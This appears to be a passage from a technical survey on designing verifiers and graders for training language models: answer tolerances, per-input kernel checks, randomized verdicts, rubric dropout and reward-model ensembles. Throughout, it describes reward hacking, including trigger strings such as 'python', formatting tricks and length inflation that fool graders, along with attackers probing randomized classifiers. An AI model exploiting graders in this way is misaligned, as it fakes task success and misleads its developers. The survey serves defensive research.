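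Egashira and colleagues then cut the accepted range in half, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. This verifier accepts fewer wrong answers than the original, but training with it produced worse models, especially with OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that the half range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. If the right answer is 79.637, a range of 10% on both sides is centred on it, but the upper half is centred on about 83.6, so a model that learns to aim for the middle of the upper half will guess too high.

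How narrow the tolerance must be also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, collapsed at every tolerance the researchers tried except 0.0001, or 0.01%, where its accuracy levelled off. They think it collapsed because it could already write nearly correct answers, so the reward did little to encourage exact ones. Even a tolerance of 0.0001 accepts 14 wrong three-decimal answers when the right answer is 79.637.

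A narrower range helps most when it is hard for the model to hit. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a set range. For most ranges, the only effect was slower training, and wrong answers passed less than 30% of the time throughout. Wide ranges were easier to exploit, and so were ranges close to the usual length of the model's answers.

These sums have exact answers, so a designer could remove the tolerance. Fingerprint matchers and graders that have to accept paraphrases still need some.

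### Why no setting may be right

In some tasks, every tolerance is too strict, too loose, or both. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why. The paper studies image classifiers, but its argument also applies to a verifier that accepts anything close enough to a known good answer.

Let f(x) be the program's verdict on an input x, and O(x) the correct verdict, which in practice means what people would say. Start with an input that the program judges correctly and change it slightly, to x*. The program can then make one of two errors:

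sensitivity error: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x)

invariance error: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x)

A verifier makes a sensitivity error when it reacts to a change that doesn't matter, and an invariance error when it fails to react to one that does. If it rightly accepted the original answer, a sensitivity error means it wrongly rejects the changed answer, and an invariance error means it wrongly accepts it.

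Suppose the reference answer is "1/2" and a verifier accepts any answer that differs from it by at most k characters. The correct answer "0.5" differs by three characters, while the incorrect answer "1/3" differs by one. If k is 3 or more, the verifier accepts both. If k is 1 or 2, it accepts only the incorrect answer. If k is 0, it rejects both. No value of k makes the verifier accept "0.5" and reject "1/3".

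Tramèr and colleagues call a measure of distance *aligned* with the task if, for every input x, all inputs with the same correct verdict as x are closer to x than any input with a different one. Counting characters is not aligned, and comparing numerical values works for this example but not for others. By relative error, 0.3333 is exactly as close to 1/3 as 10,001 is to 10,000, though usually only the first is acceptable.

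A designer can add a rule for whole numbers, then more rules for other exceptions. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because such a distance would let one classify any new input correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

This result is less discouraging for answer checking than for image recognition. A checker with an answer key only has to recognize the right answer, which is often much easier than finding it. Its distance measure also needs to work only near that answer.

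Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off with images of handwritten digits. One model came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, it would name the right digit even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used changes within this limit to turn digits into other digits. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and on only 12% of those the researchers altered by hand, about the same as guessing. The guarantee still held, but it covered images that now showed a different digit.

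A slightly smaller limit would have been much safer. When the researchers altered images by hand, people saw a different digit in 26% of them with a limit of 0.3 and in 88% with a limit of 0.4. But even models that resisted only very small changes, below 0.1, made more invariance errors than unprotected models. The images are unusually simple, but the researchers chose them because no other image task at the time had models that strongly resisted small changes.

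### A tolerance for each input

A verifier can avoid part of this problem by calculating a different tolerance for each input. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) presents numoracle, a tool that does this for GPU kernels.

Adding 1,000,000 and −999,999 gives 1, and so does adding 0.5 and 0.5. If these numbers are rounded results, the errors in the large ones can be far bigger, so a correct kernel can be much less accurate on the first sum. The usual tolerance depends only on the result, so it is the same for both sums.

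Shi measured how much the necessary tolerance varies for a 16-bit kernel that computes the gradients of RMSNorm, an operation that divides a row of numbers by their typical size. On ordinary random inputs, every correct version passed with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.00625. On rows close to zero, where the division magnifies rounding errors, both tolerances had to be 0.125, or 20 times as large. A fixed tolerance that suits those rows is therefore far too loose for ordinary inputs.

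To use numoracle, a developer writes a short reference program and specifies where the kernel rounds and to what precision, but leaves the order of additions open. The tool runs this program in 64-bit arithmetic on the same input as the kernel. For each number in the output, it calculates an accurate value v and a limit B on the rounding error that a correct kernel should make. It accepts the kernel's number o if

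|o − v| ≤ B

Yao and colleagues set limits like this for single operations, whereas numoracle tracks errors through a whole kernel. It also checks the final rounding. If the result before storage lies between 6.7 and 6.8 and the format holds only whole numbers, a correct kernel must store 7, so a kernel that cuts off the decimals and stores 6 fails.

Shi tested numoracle on 13 operations from three open-source libraries. A program inserted small faults into the kernels, such as rounding too early or shifting a boundary by one, and 124 of these faults changed the output. On the main set of inputs, numoracle caught 116 of the 124, while four fixed rules each caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs on each of two GPUs. These runs included correct kernels and versions with harmless changes.

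The fixed rules raised false alarms. The default tolerances in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, rejected 24% of correct runs from one of the three libraries and all 480 from another. One reason is that the usual reference program can be less accurate than the kernel. In one case the accurate value was about 0.0014649. The kernel returned 0.0014648, but the reference returned 0.0018158. Compared with these defaults, numoracle reduced both false alarms and missed errors, which moving a threshold cannot do.

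A carefully tuned fixed tolerance is a stronger competitor. Shi used hindsight to choose the best tolerance for each operation and number format in the library with the most faults. These tolerances caught 52 of 53 faults with no false alarms, while numoracle caught 50. But on rows close to zero, the same tolerances rejected 70% of correct runs, while numoracle rejected none. Shi also tried 400 settings tuned without hindsight. None of the settings that kept false alarms to 1% or less in every group of inputs caught more than 31 of the 53 faults. numoracle's main advantage is therefore on inputs unlike those used for tuning.

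Shi also tested numoracle on seven real numerical problems that had been fixed in two of the libraries. It detected six of them and did not reject any repaired version. The seventh fix had made the kernel copy another program's rounding, which did not make it more accurate.

Checking an output with the tool typically takes about 80 times as long as running the kernel, though still only milliseconds. On some inputs with unusually large values, the check was inconclusive. The limits are also calculated on the assumption that rounding errors average out to zero, which can fail if, for example, all the inputs are identical. A mode without this assumption uses wider limits and catches somewhat fewer faults. Shi did not train a model against the tool, so the results do not show how well the tool would work against one that searches for errors within its limits.

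### Which way tolerances drift

Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances and estimates that developers loosened them about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One current test has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. Developers probably loosen tolerances more often because a false rejection interrupts someone's work, while a false acceptance usually goes unnoticed.

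However, a loose tolerance is not always the main problem. One test in vLLM, a library for running language models, mostly used tolerances of 0.5 and missed a bug that corrupted outputs. The developers fixed the bug and reduced the tolerances to at most 0.01. But when Shi applied the old tolerances to 80 runs that triggered the bug, they were tight enough to detect it in 75. The original test had missed it largely because it compared only a small part of the output and left out some of the affected cases. The tighter test missed a second bug in the same code, which remained until a later release. Numoracle detected this second bug in 83 of 90 runs on inputs chosen to expose it.

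### What one run can reveal

Even a perfectly fitted acceptance region will include some outputs from faulty kernels, because a verifier that accepts all correct kernels must accept any output that a correct kernel could have produced from the same input.

RMSNorm, for example, adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. If a kernel adds it in the wrong place, the result on an ordinary row changes by about one part in a million, far less than the rounding error in a 16-bit format. On rows close to zero, the same mistake changes the result by orders of magnitude, and numoracle caught it every time. The tester needs a different input to find this fault, and a narrower region would not help.

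Combining results from many runs can help distinguish a recurring fault from random noise, but not necessarily from the consistent biases of correct kernels. In Shi's tests, one correct kernel deviated from the accurate value in the same direction in every run. A test that combined runs would have to allow for such biases, and could therefore miss a fault that fell within that allowance.

### Checking the steps in between

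Tests that check only the final output can miss errors that later operations hide. In *MKEvolve*, Yoo, Saha and colleagues (2026) show this with two standard parts of a language model, an attention block and a feed-forward block, each of which performs several operations in sequence. They inserted five common programming mistakes into the attention block and six into the feed-forward block, then ran each version 20 times in a 16-bit format.

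| Absolute tolerance | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Rejects every correct output | Rejects every correct output |
| 0.01 | Misses 2 of 5 mistakes | Rejects every correct output |
| 0.1 | Misses 2 of 5 mistakes | Misses 2 of 6 mistakes |
| Set separately for each operation | Misses 1 of 5 mistakes | Misses 1 of 6 mistakes |

None of the three fixed tolerances accepted the correct versions and caught every mistake. To find out whether any tolerance could, Yoo and colleagues calculated what they call the *feasibility gap*:

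gap = smallest error of the faulty version − largest error of the correct version

A tolerance set between the two errors separates the versions perfectly, but only if the gap is positive. One of the mistakes replaced GELU, a function inside the feed-forward block, with a rough approximation. The gap for this mistake was −0.002 in the final output, so no tolerance could reliably catch it there, but it was +0.016 immediately after the GELU step.

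The researchers set the separate tolerances by running the correct version 20 times, recording the largest error at each operation, and adding three standard deviations. These tolerances rejected no correct 16-bit output. They caught the GELU mistake in every run and one of the attention mistakes in 12 of 20 runs.

The error that went undetected in both blocks was adding numbers in 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit. It resembles the most common exploit in Nvidia's kernel benchmark, so separate tolerances may be poor at catching an error that rewarding speed encourages.

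The case study is small, and the two approaches performed almost equally in 32-bit arithmetic. Checking each operation also requires a kernel that outputs its intermediate results, which many fast kernels don't do because they merge several operations into one.

### Retraining on known failures

Nobody can calculate the right acceptance region for a language-model grader, so developers adjust it with training examples. Gupta and Joshi describe one attempt, in the study where half the training runs on mathematics problems had collapsed. The researchers searched for short strings that made the grader accept wrong answers, then trained it to reject them.

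Training policies against the retrained grader reduced the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 across ten runs. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the improvement in the average. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused across two sets of problems.

But when the researchers repeated the search on the retrained graders, they found new strings that still passed between 8.75% and 31% of the time. As with biometric matchers trained on synthetic noise, the protection did not fully extend beyond the training examples.

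Whether that is good enough depends partly on how hard the problems are. If a policy solves a problem 20% of the time, a string that passes 31% of the time earns more reward than an honest attempt, and one that passes 8.75% of the time earns less. Retraining can therefore prevent a collapse without removing every false acceptance, as long as honest attempts pass more often than the exploits, which is least likely on the hardest problems.

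Another group in the survey added truncated answers, labelled as wrong, to its grader's training data. The grader then accepted known empty answers only 0.1% of the time, but the group didn't train a policy against it. Using a more accurate grader can also bring little benefit. In one case, a far more accurate mathematics checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi found just seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models.

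Designers can repair test suites and rule-based checkers more precisely because they can see what these verifiers leave out. In Zhang's coding experiment, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false acceptances. On the logic puzzles where a model had learned to list labels instead of finding the rule, a redesigned checker kept the training reward close to the true reward.

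## Does randomizing the verdict help?

A policy can learn to exploit a systematic error because the verifier makes the same mistake every time. Random errors mostly just slow learning. A designer might therefore add randomness to the verdicts so that no exploit works reliably.

A verifier can use randomness in at least three ways. With a *random threshold*, it repeatedly draws a new threshold at random. With a *random verdict*, it decides clear cases as usual but accepts inputs in the acceptance margin only some of the time. With a *random check*, it chooses at random which of several tests to apply. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe versions of all three from earlier security research. One spam filter, for example, chose at random among 100 ways of weighting its component classifiers.

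### From a step to a slope

Training maximizes the average reward. With a pass-or-fail verifier, as Moya and colleagues point out, this depends only on how often answers pass, whether or not they are right. If the verdict is random, an answer's expected reward is its probability of passing. For an answer with score s and a random threshold T, this is

expected reward = Pr(T ≤ s)

The table compares a fixed threshold of 4 with one drawn evenly from the range between 3 and 5.

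| Score | Expected reward, fixed threshold | Expected reward, random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

With the fixed threshold, the policy gains nothing by improving from 3.2 to 3.8, or from 4.2 to 5. With the random threshold, a higher score raises the chance of passing, so the policy can keep gaining until it scores 5 and passes every time. On average, it learns as if the verifier gave partial marks.

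Randomizing the threshold can help when better answers score higher, but not when a flaw in the verifier raises the score. Suppose the verifier checks a number and draws its tolerance evenly between 0 and 10%. An answer that is off by 5% passes half the time and an exact answer always passes, so training pushes the model toward the exact answer. But if a certain phrase raises the score to 10, as in an earlier example, an answer with the phrase passes at every threshold. Randomizing can even make a flaw easier for the model to find. A phrase that raises a bad answer's score from 3.2 to 3.8 earns nothing under the fixed threshold, but it makes the answer more likely to pass under a random one.

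A random threshold can also be worse for ordinary inputs. In the example with two bell curves, drawing the threshold at random between 3 and 5 gives a false rejection rate of 19.5% and a false acceptance rate of 0.019%. A fixed threshold of 4 lowers both rates, to 15.9% and 0.0032%.

How often the verifier draws a threshold also matters. If it draws a new one for each answer, then 16% of the time an answer scoring 3.8 passes while one scoring 4.2 fails, and training favours the worse answer. This can't happen if all the answers to a problem share one threshold.

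Randomizing the verdict within the margin does not favor right answers over near misses. If the verifier accepts half the answers there at random, a near miss and a right answer in unusual wording both have an expected reward of 0.5. The policy then has a reason to give exact answers in the standard form, if it can. When the verifier instead picks a test at random, the expected reward is the average over the possible tests. An exploit that passes seven of ten equally likely tests has an expected reward of 0.7, and one that passes all ten has an expected reward of 1.

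Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without making right answers less likely. Randomizing the verdict adds no information about which answers are right, so it can't provide this guarantee either. It helps only if it sometimes rejects bad answers that would otherwise pass. Using a perfect verifier at some steps does add information about which answers are right.

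### The case from game theory

There is a theoretical argument for random thresholds when the searcher is a person who can adapt. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model a game between a defender, who decides what to flag, and someone who may be an attacker or an ordinary user. The attacker chooses an attack v and receives

payoff = R(v) − c (if flagged), or R(v) (if not)

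where R(v) is the reward from the attack and c is the cost of being caught. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays for flagging ordinary users.

A fixed threshold is usually unstable. If the defender flags every attack worth 5 or more, the attacker chooses one worth slightly less. The defender can then gain by lowering the threshold, and the attacker by changing its attack again. The game reaches equilibrium only when both sides randomize so that neither can gain by changing strategy.

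At that point, every attack the attacker uses must have the same average payoff. Suppose three attacks are worth 2, 4 and 6, and the penalty for being caught is 10. If the defender flags them with probabilities of 0%, 20% and 40%, each has an average payoff of 2. The defender can achieve this by setting the threshold at 4 a fifth of the time, at 6 another fifth, and flagging nothing otherwise. The attacker still profits, but no longer gains by choosing a bigger attack.

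This result assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and how ordinary users behave, and that they choose once, at the same time. It also assumes that the penalty for being caught is the same for every attack, and that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues say this last assumption fits a malicious app that makes money before the app store removes it. It fails for spam, because a blocked email earns nothing.

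A policy in training is more like the spammer. A rejected answer earns nothing, and the policy submits thousands of answers, so it learns from the average verdict. The model does imply one change, which is to penalize rejected answers. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point and a random check catches an exploit one time in five. If the policy only loses the reward when caught, the exploit still earns 0.8 on average. If it also loses 4 points each time, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. But correct answers that the check wrongly rejected would incur the same penalty.

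In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) study a game in which the defender draws a classifier at random and the attacker draws altered versions of, say, a spam email. The game penalizes the attacker more for larger alterations, and each side knows the other's objective and options. They tested the resulting classifiers against an attacker with perfect knowledge, allowing a false rejection rate of 1%.

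In their summary, the researchers report a better trade-off between catching attacks and wrongly rejecting legitimate inputs, in tests on handwritten digits, spam and malware. On both digit tasks, however, the method only matched the better of the existing secure classifiers. The researchers explain that preparing for an attacker mainly moves the boundary closer to the legitimate examples, which tightens the verifier. In their account, randomness makes the imagined attacker less extreme, so the designer does not tighten the verifier too much.

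### Repeating the question

An attacker who can submit the same input several times can overcome much of the randomness. Sethi and colleagues simulated this on five datasets, including one for recognizing phishing pages and one for telling people from bots by their mouse movements. The defender had a group of classifiers, each using half of the available features, and accepted an input with a probability equal to the share that voted to accept it. The attacker sent probes, noted which passed, and built new attacks from those.

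The attack's success rate fell by 22.9% on average when the attacker trusted each random verdict. When the attacker instead sent every probe five times and kept only those that passed every time, the success rate rose by 16.7%, leaving a difference of only 5.1% from attacks on a similar group of classifiers without randomness.

Five repetitions filter out inputs that pass by luck. An input that passes half the time has a 3% chance of passing five times in a row, while one that passes 99% of the time has a 95% chance. The attacker therefore ends up with inputs that nearly all the classifiers accept, just as a policy facing a random threshold ends up with answers that pass at every threshold.

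The repetition requires five times as many queries, so randomness is more useful in a system that limits attempts. The defender could also return the same verdict whenever an input is resubmitted, though the attacker could respond by making trivial changes to it. An attacker who needs only one acceptance doesn't have to learn anything, because an input that passes half the time will pass at least once in five tries 97% of the time.

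A policy repeats its queries as a normal part of training. If it uses the same phrase in thousands of answers, the training updates average the verdicts on that phrase.

Sethi and colleagues also describe a result by Vorobeychik and Li on when to randomize. Choosing between classifiers with equal probability was the best defence against attackers who wanted a particular input to pass, but not randomizing was best against attackers who would use any input that passed. A policy in training is closer to the second kind of attacker, because any accepted answer earns the reward.

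### Exploits that work part of the time

In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, Egashira and colleagues also tried triggers that worked only some of the time. In the original experiment, a wrong answer containing "python" always passed, and training collapsed. When such an answer passed 80% of the time, the model learned much more slowly but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100, but was still below normal at the end. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

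The two errors that had caused plateaus, the trigger "Certainly" and the tolerance for numbers close to the right answer, also did less damage when they occurred less often.

The case of the retrained graders suggested that honest work wins when it passes more often than the exploit. By that rule, the exploit should have spread here, because a wrong answer containing "python" passed 50% of the time, while the models got only about 20% of the sums right at the start.

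The rule has to account for how the model improves. With a perfect verifier, both models eventually got more than 85% of the sums right. An exploit that passes 50% of the time loses its advantage once the model solves more than half the sums honestly. An exploit that passes 80% of the time keeps its advantage much longer, and one that always passes never loses it.

The exploit also has to become common before honest work overtakes it. If 1% of answers contain the trigger, only about 4% of groups of four include one, so training has few chances to reinforce it. The outcome also depends on whether the trigger replaces correct working, as "python" did.

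A partly effective exploit is also easier to recover from. A trigger that always works stops all learning once every answer contains it. If it works 80% of the time, there is only a 41% chance that four wrong answers containing it will all pass. Right answers always pass, so training still favours them. Once every answer contains the trigger, its effect is the same as accepting 80% of wrong answers at random. The quantity J, which determines the direction of learning under random errors, is then 0.2 rather than 0. This may explain why the Qwen model recovered, although Egashira and colleagues did not test this.

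These results probably show the method at its best, because the verifier randomized only its false acceptances and still accepted every right answer. A designer who doesn't know which answers in the margin are wrong would have to reject some right ones too. An exploit that passes 50% of the time would also keep its advantage on problems that the model never learns to solve more than half the time.

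### Leaving out parts of a rubric

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a language model against a random threshold. The closest direct test is Scale AI's *Rubric Dropout*, which leaves out a random share of a rubric's criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. All the answers to a question are graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

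The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers on separate benchmarks using the full rubrics. The table shows the average of Sonnet's scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size and subject | No criteria dropped | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
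| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. On science questions, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, the peak was almost the same without dropout (31.2) and with it (31.5), so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

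Most settings had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, which scored 26.2 in one run with half the criteria dropped and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gain in the table disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. The largest model's gains in science are more convincing because they are at least twice the difference between those two runs.

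*Rubric Dropout* proves that dropout does not change which of two answers has the higher expected score, so it is not obvious why dropout should help. If f is the share of criteria dropped, the average difference between the two answers' total points is multiplied by 1 − f. But training then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can change the balance between answers.

Suppose two of four answers use a stock phrase to meet one extra criterion, and the answers are otherwise equal. With the full rubric, those two have an advantage of +1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, their advantage is +1 when the extra criterion is kept and 0 when it is dropped, so it averages 0.5. If the two answers are instead better on four separate criteria, their advantage is +1 whenever at least one of the four remains. This happens 15 times out of 16, so the average is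 about 0.94. Dropout therefore favours broad improvements over tricks that satisfy a single criterion. The researchers offer a similar explanation but treat it as an intuition.

A trick that satisfies several criteria is harder to discourage. In one medical rubric, two criteria rewarded saying that a particular elbow injury is most common at age 2 to 3. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. The researchers therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised scores from the stronger grader by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The repeated runs again raise doubts about the smaller gains.

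Dropout also can't penalize a fault that none of the criteria mention. *RubricArmor* makes the related objection that such methods don't repair the defects in the rubric. If nearly all the criteria reward adding content, as in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, most random selections will reward it too. Wang and colleagues say that dynamic rubrics can also reduce reward hacking, but they did not test this.

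### What randomness costs

Randomizing the verdict means that a verifier can accept one answer and reject another that is equally good. This may not matter much in training, where the policy submits thousands of answers and an unlucky rejection harms no one. It matters more when a login system rejects one of two equally good fingerprint scans, or a safety classifier allows one chemist's question and blocks the same question from another. Randomizing can also change a benchmark ranking by chance.

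Random verdicts also make learning noisier, which caused long delays in some of the arithmetic experiments. The harm to learning was much smaller in *Rubric Dropout*. In medicine, with half the criteria dropped, the largest model's average training score on the full rubric was 97.6%, compared with 98.0% without dropout.

Finally, a random verifier is harder to audit. If an exploit passes 20% of the time, an auditor who tries it once has an 80% chance of missing it, and one who tries it ten times still has an 11% chance. Two auditors can also get different verdicts on the same answer. *Rubric Dropout* reduces these problems by selecting criteria with a formula based on the question's ID number and the training step, so anyone with the records can reproduce the selection. The grader still judges every criterion, so the developer can record the full score alongside the one used in training.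 A login system or safety classifier would have to keep such a formula secret, because an attacker who knew it could predict when the check would be lenient.

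## Do ensembles of verifiers help?

An *ensemble* is a group of verifiers that produces one combined verdict or score. A second verifier can add information about which answers are right, and if it makes different mistakes from the first, an exploit that fools one will often fail against the other. How much an ensemble helps depends on the rule for combining its members' outputs and on how often they make the same mistake.

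### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose three verifiers make independent errors, and each has the error rates from the example with two bell curves at a threshold of 3.

| Rule | Impostors accepted | Genuine inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 1 in 741 | 2.3% |
| All three must accept | 1 in 406 million | 6.7% |
| Any one may accept | 1 in 247 | 0.001% |
| Two of the three must accept | 1 in 183,000 | 0.15% |
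| The average score must exceed 3 | 1 in 10 million | 0.03% |

When all three verifiers must accept, their false acceptance rates multiply (0.00135³), but a genuine input has three chances to be rejected. Lowering each threshold to 2.57 brings false rejections back to 2.3%, and the group still accepts only one impostor in 8 million. Averaging the verifiers' scores reduces both errors because independent noise partly cancels.

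Developers who combine reward models usually take the average, the worst score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

penalized score = average − λ · variance

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three answers each deserve a 5, and λ is 0.5.

| Scores from three reward models | Average | Worst score | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9, 5, 4 | 6 | 4 | 3.7 |
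| 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

One model overrates the second answer, which beats the first when the scores are averaged but loses under the other two rules. All three models overrate the third answer, so no rule helps. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that all members of a group make on the same input.

### Faking one trait out of two

Designers of systems that check both a face and a fingerprint long assumed that an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, tested this with scores from 517 people. Their system used a common rule, which accepts a pair of scores if

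p(scores | genuine user) / p(scores | impostor) ≥ t

where t is the threshold. To simulate a perfect fake, they replaced an impostor's score on one matcher with a score that the genuine user had obtained. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the system accepted 10% of impostors with a perfect fake face and about 70% of those with a perfect fake fingerprint.

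This could happen without the two matchers sharing an error, because the rule lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. If both matchers followed the two bell curves, the rule would amount to adding the scores, and a threshold of 4.37 for the sum would accept 0.1% of ordinary impostors. A perfect fake of one trait would raise an impostor's average sum from 0 to 5, so the system would accept the impostor 67% of the time.

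In the same example, requiring each score to exceed 3 would stop almost every impostor with a single fake. Real matchers don't fit the example as neatly. In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) compared several rules on newer collections of actual fakes, setting each threshold to reject 2% of genuine users.

| Rule | Ordinary impostors accepted | Fake fingerprints accepted | Fake faces accepted |
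|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product of the scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Lowest score | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Ratio of probabilities | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Ratio of probabilities, adjusted for perfect fakes | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Classifier trained on simulated imperfect fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

Using the lowest score is the same as requiring both matchers to accept at a common threshold. This rule accepted the most fake fingerprints, even though it sounds like the safest. This is probably because genuine users sometimes score badly on one trait, so the threshold had to be very low to keep false rejections at 2%.

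The 2016 study also criticizes the assumption of perfect fakes, including in some of its authors' earlier work. Real fakes usually score somewhere between impostors and genuine users, which the researchers model as

fake score = α · genuine score + (1 − α) · impostor score

A perfect fake has an α of 1. In the collections studied, α averaged about 0.08 for fingerprints cast in alginate and 0.40 for those cast in latex. For faces, it averaged about 0.38 for photographs taken without the target's cooperation, and 0.91 for photographs taken with the target's cooperation and shown on a laptop screen.

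Worst-case tests therefore overstate the danger and can also lead to worse designs. The rule adjusted for perfect fakes accepted more of the fake fingerprints that were actually made than the unadjusted rule did, though the results varied greatly between runs. The old assumption was still wrong, because faking only the fingerprint worked at least 17.9% of the time with every rule in the table, while most of the rules accepted almost no ordinary impostors. The fingerprints came from cooperating volunteers, which makes good copies easier to produce.

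### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues had measured. They used the same design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models, trained on the same data from the same pretrained model. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, they also reversed 25% of the preference labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

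In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with the reversed labels. Of the three rules (average, worst score and penalized score), only the average led to a decline in the gold score, and only with the reversed labels.

The decline was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the worst score or the penalized score reduced it, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

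Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human labels. To test whether reward models built on the same pretrained model are too alike, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

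All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed on the answers that optimization selected. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate each other's choices.

The researchers then compared ensembles of five. When the largest reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts, a bigger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting model at these rates:

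| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

In reinforcement learning, true reward often declined with single reward models and with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, the larger reward model used as the evaluator recorded a decline only for ensembles of the smallest models. But this evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Evaluation by a separate language model, which had not seen that data, showed more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse.

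Some exploits persisted with every ensemble. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, lists made up roughly half of the policy's answers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, policies learned to write very short summaries and leave out numbers. Ensembles barely helped there, probably because the same simple strategy could earn a high score from every reward model.

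Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for borderline cases but not for answers far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths that the data did not cover.

The two studies also disagree about the best rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences. The plain average was usually the best or close to it, and taking the worst score was generally inferior. One problem with taking the worst score is that reward models need not use the same scale. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, one model may score every answer 10 points higher than another. The lowest score then nearly always comes from the other model, and the first has almost no influence. Eisenstein and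 colleagues avoided this by adding a training term that pulled the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose there are J judges whose errors all have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The error of their average score then has variance

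v = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Independent judges would have a variance of σ²/J. The *effective number* of judges is the number of independent ones that would do equally well:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.44 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2.0, independent judges. As the number of judges grows, this effective number rises toward an upper limit of 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

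| Number of judges | Effective number, ρ = 0 | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | Effective number, ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2.3 |

Lowering the correlation from 0.44 to 0.2 therefore does far more for nine judges than adding 91 others like them.
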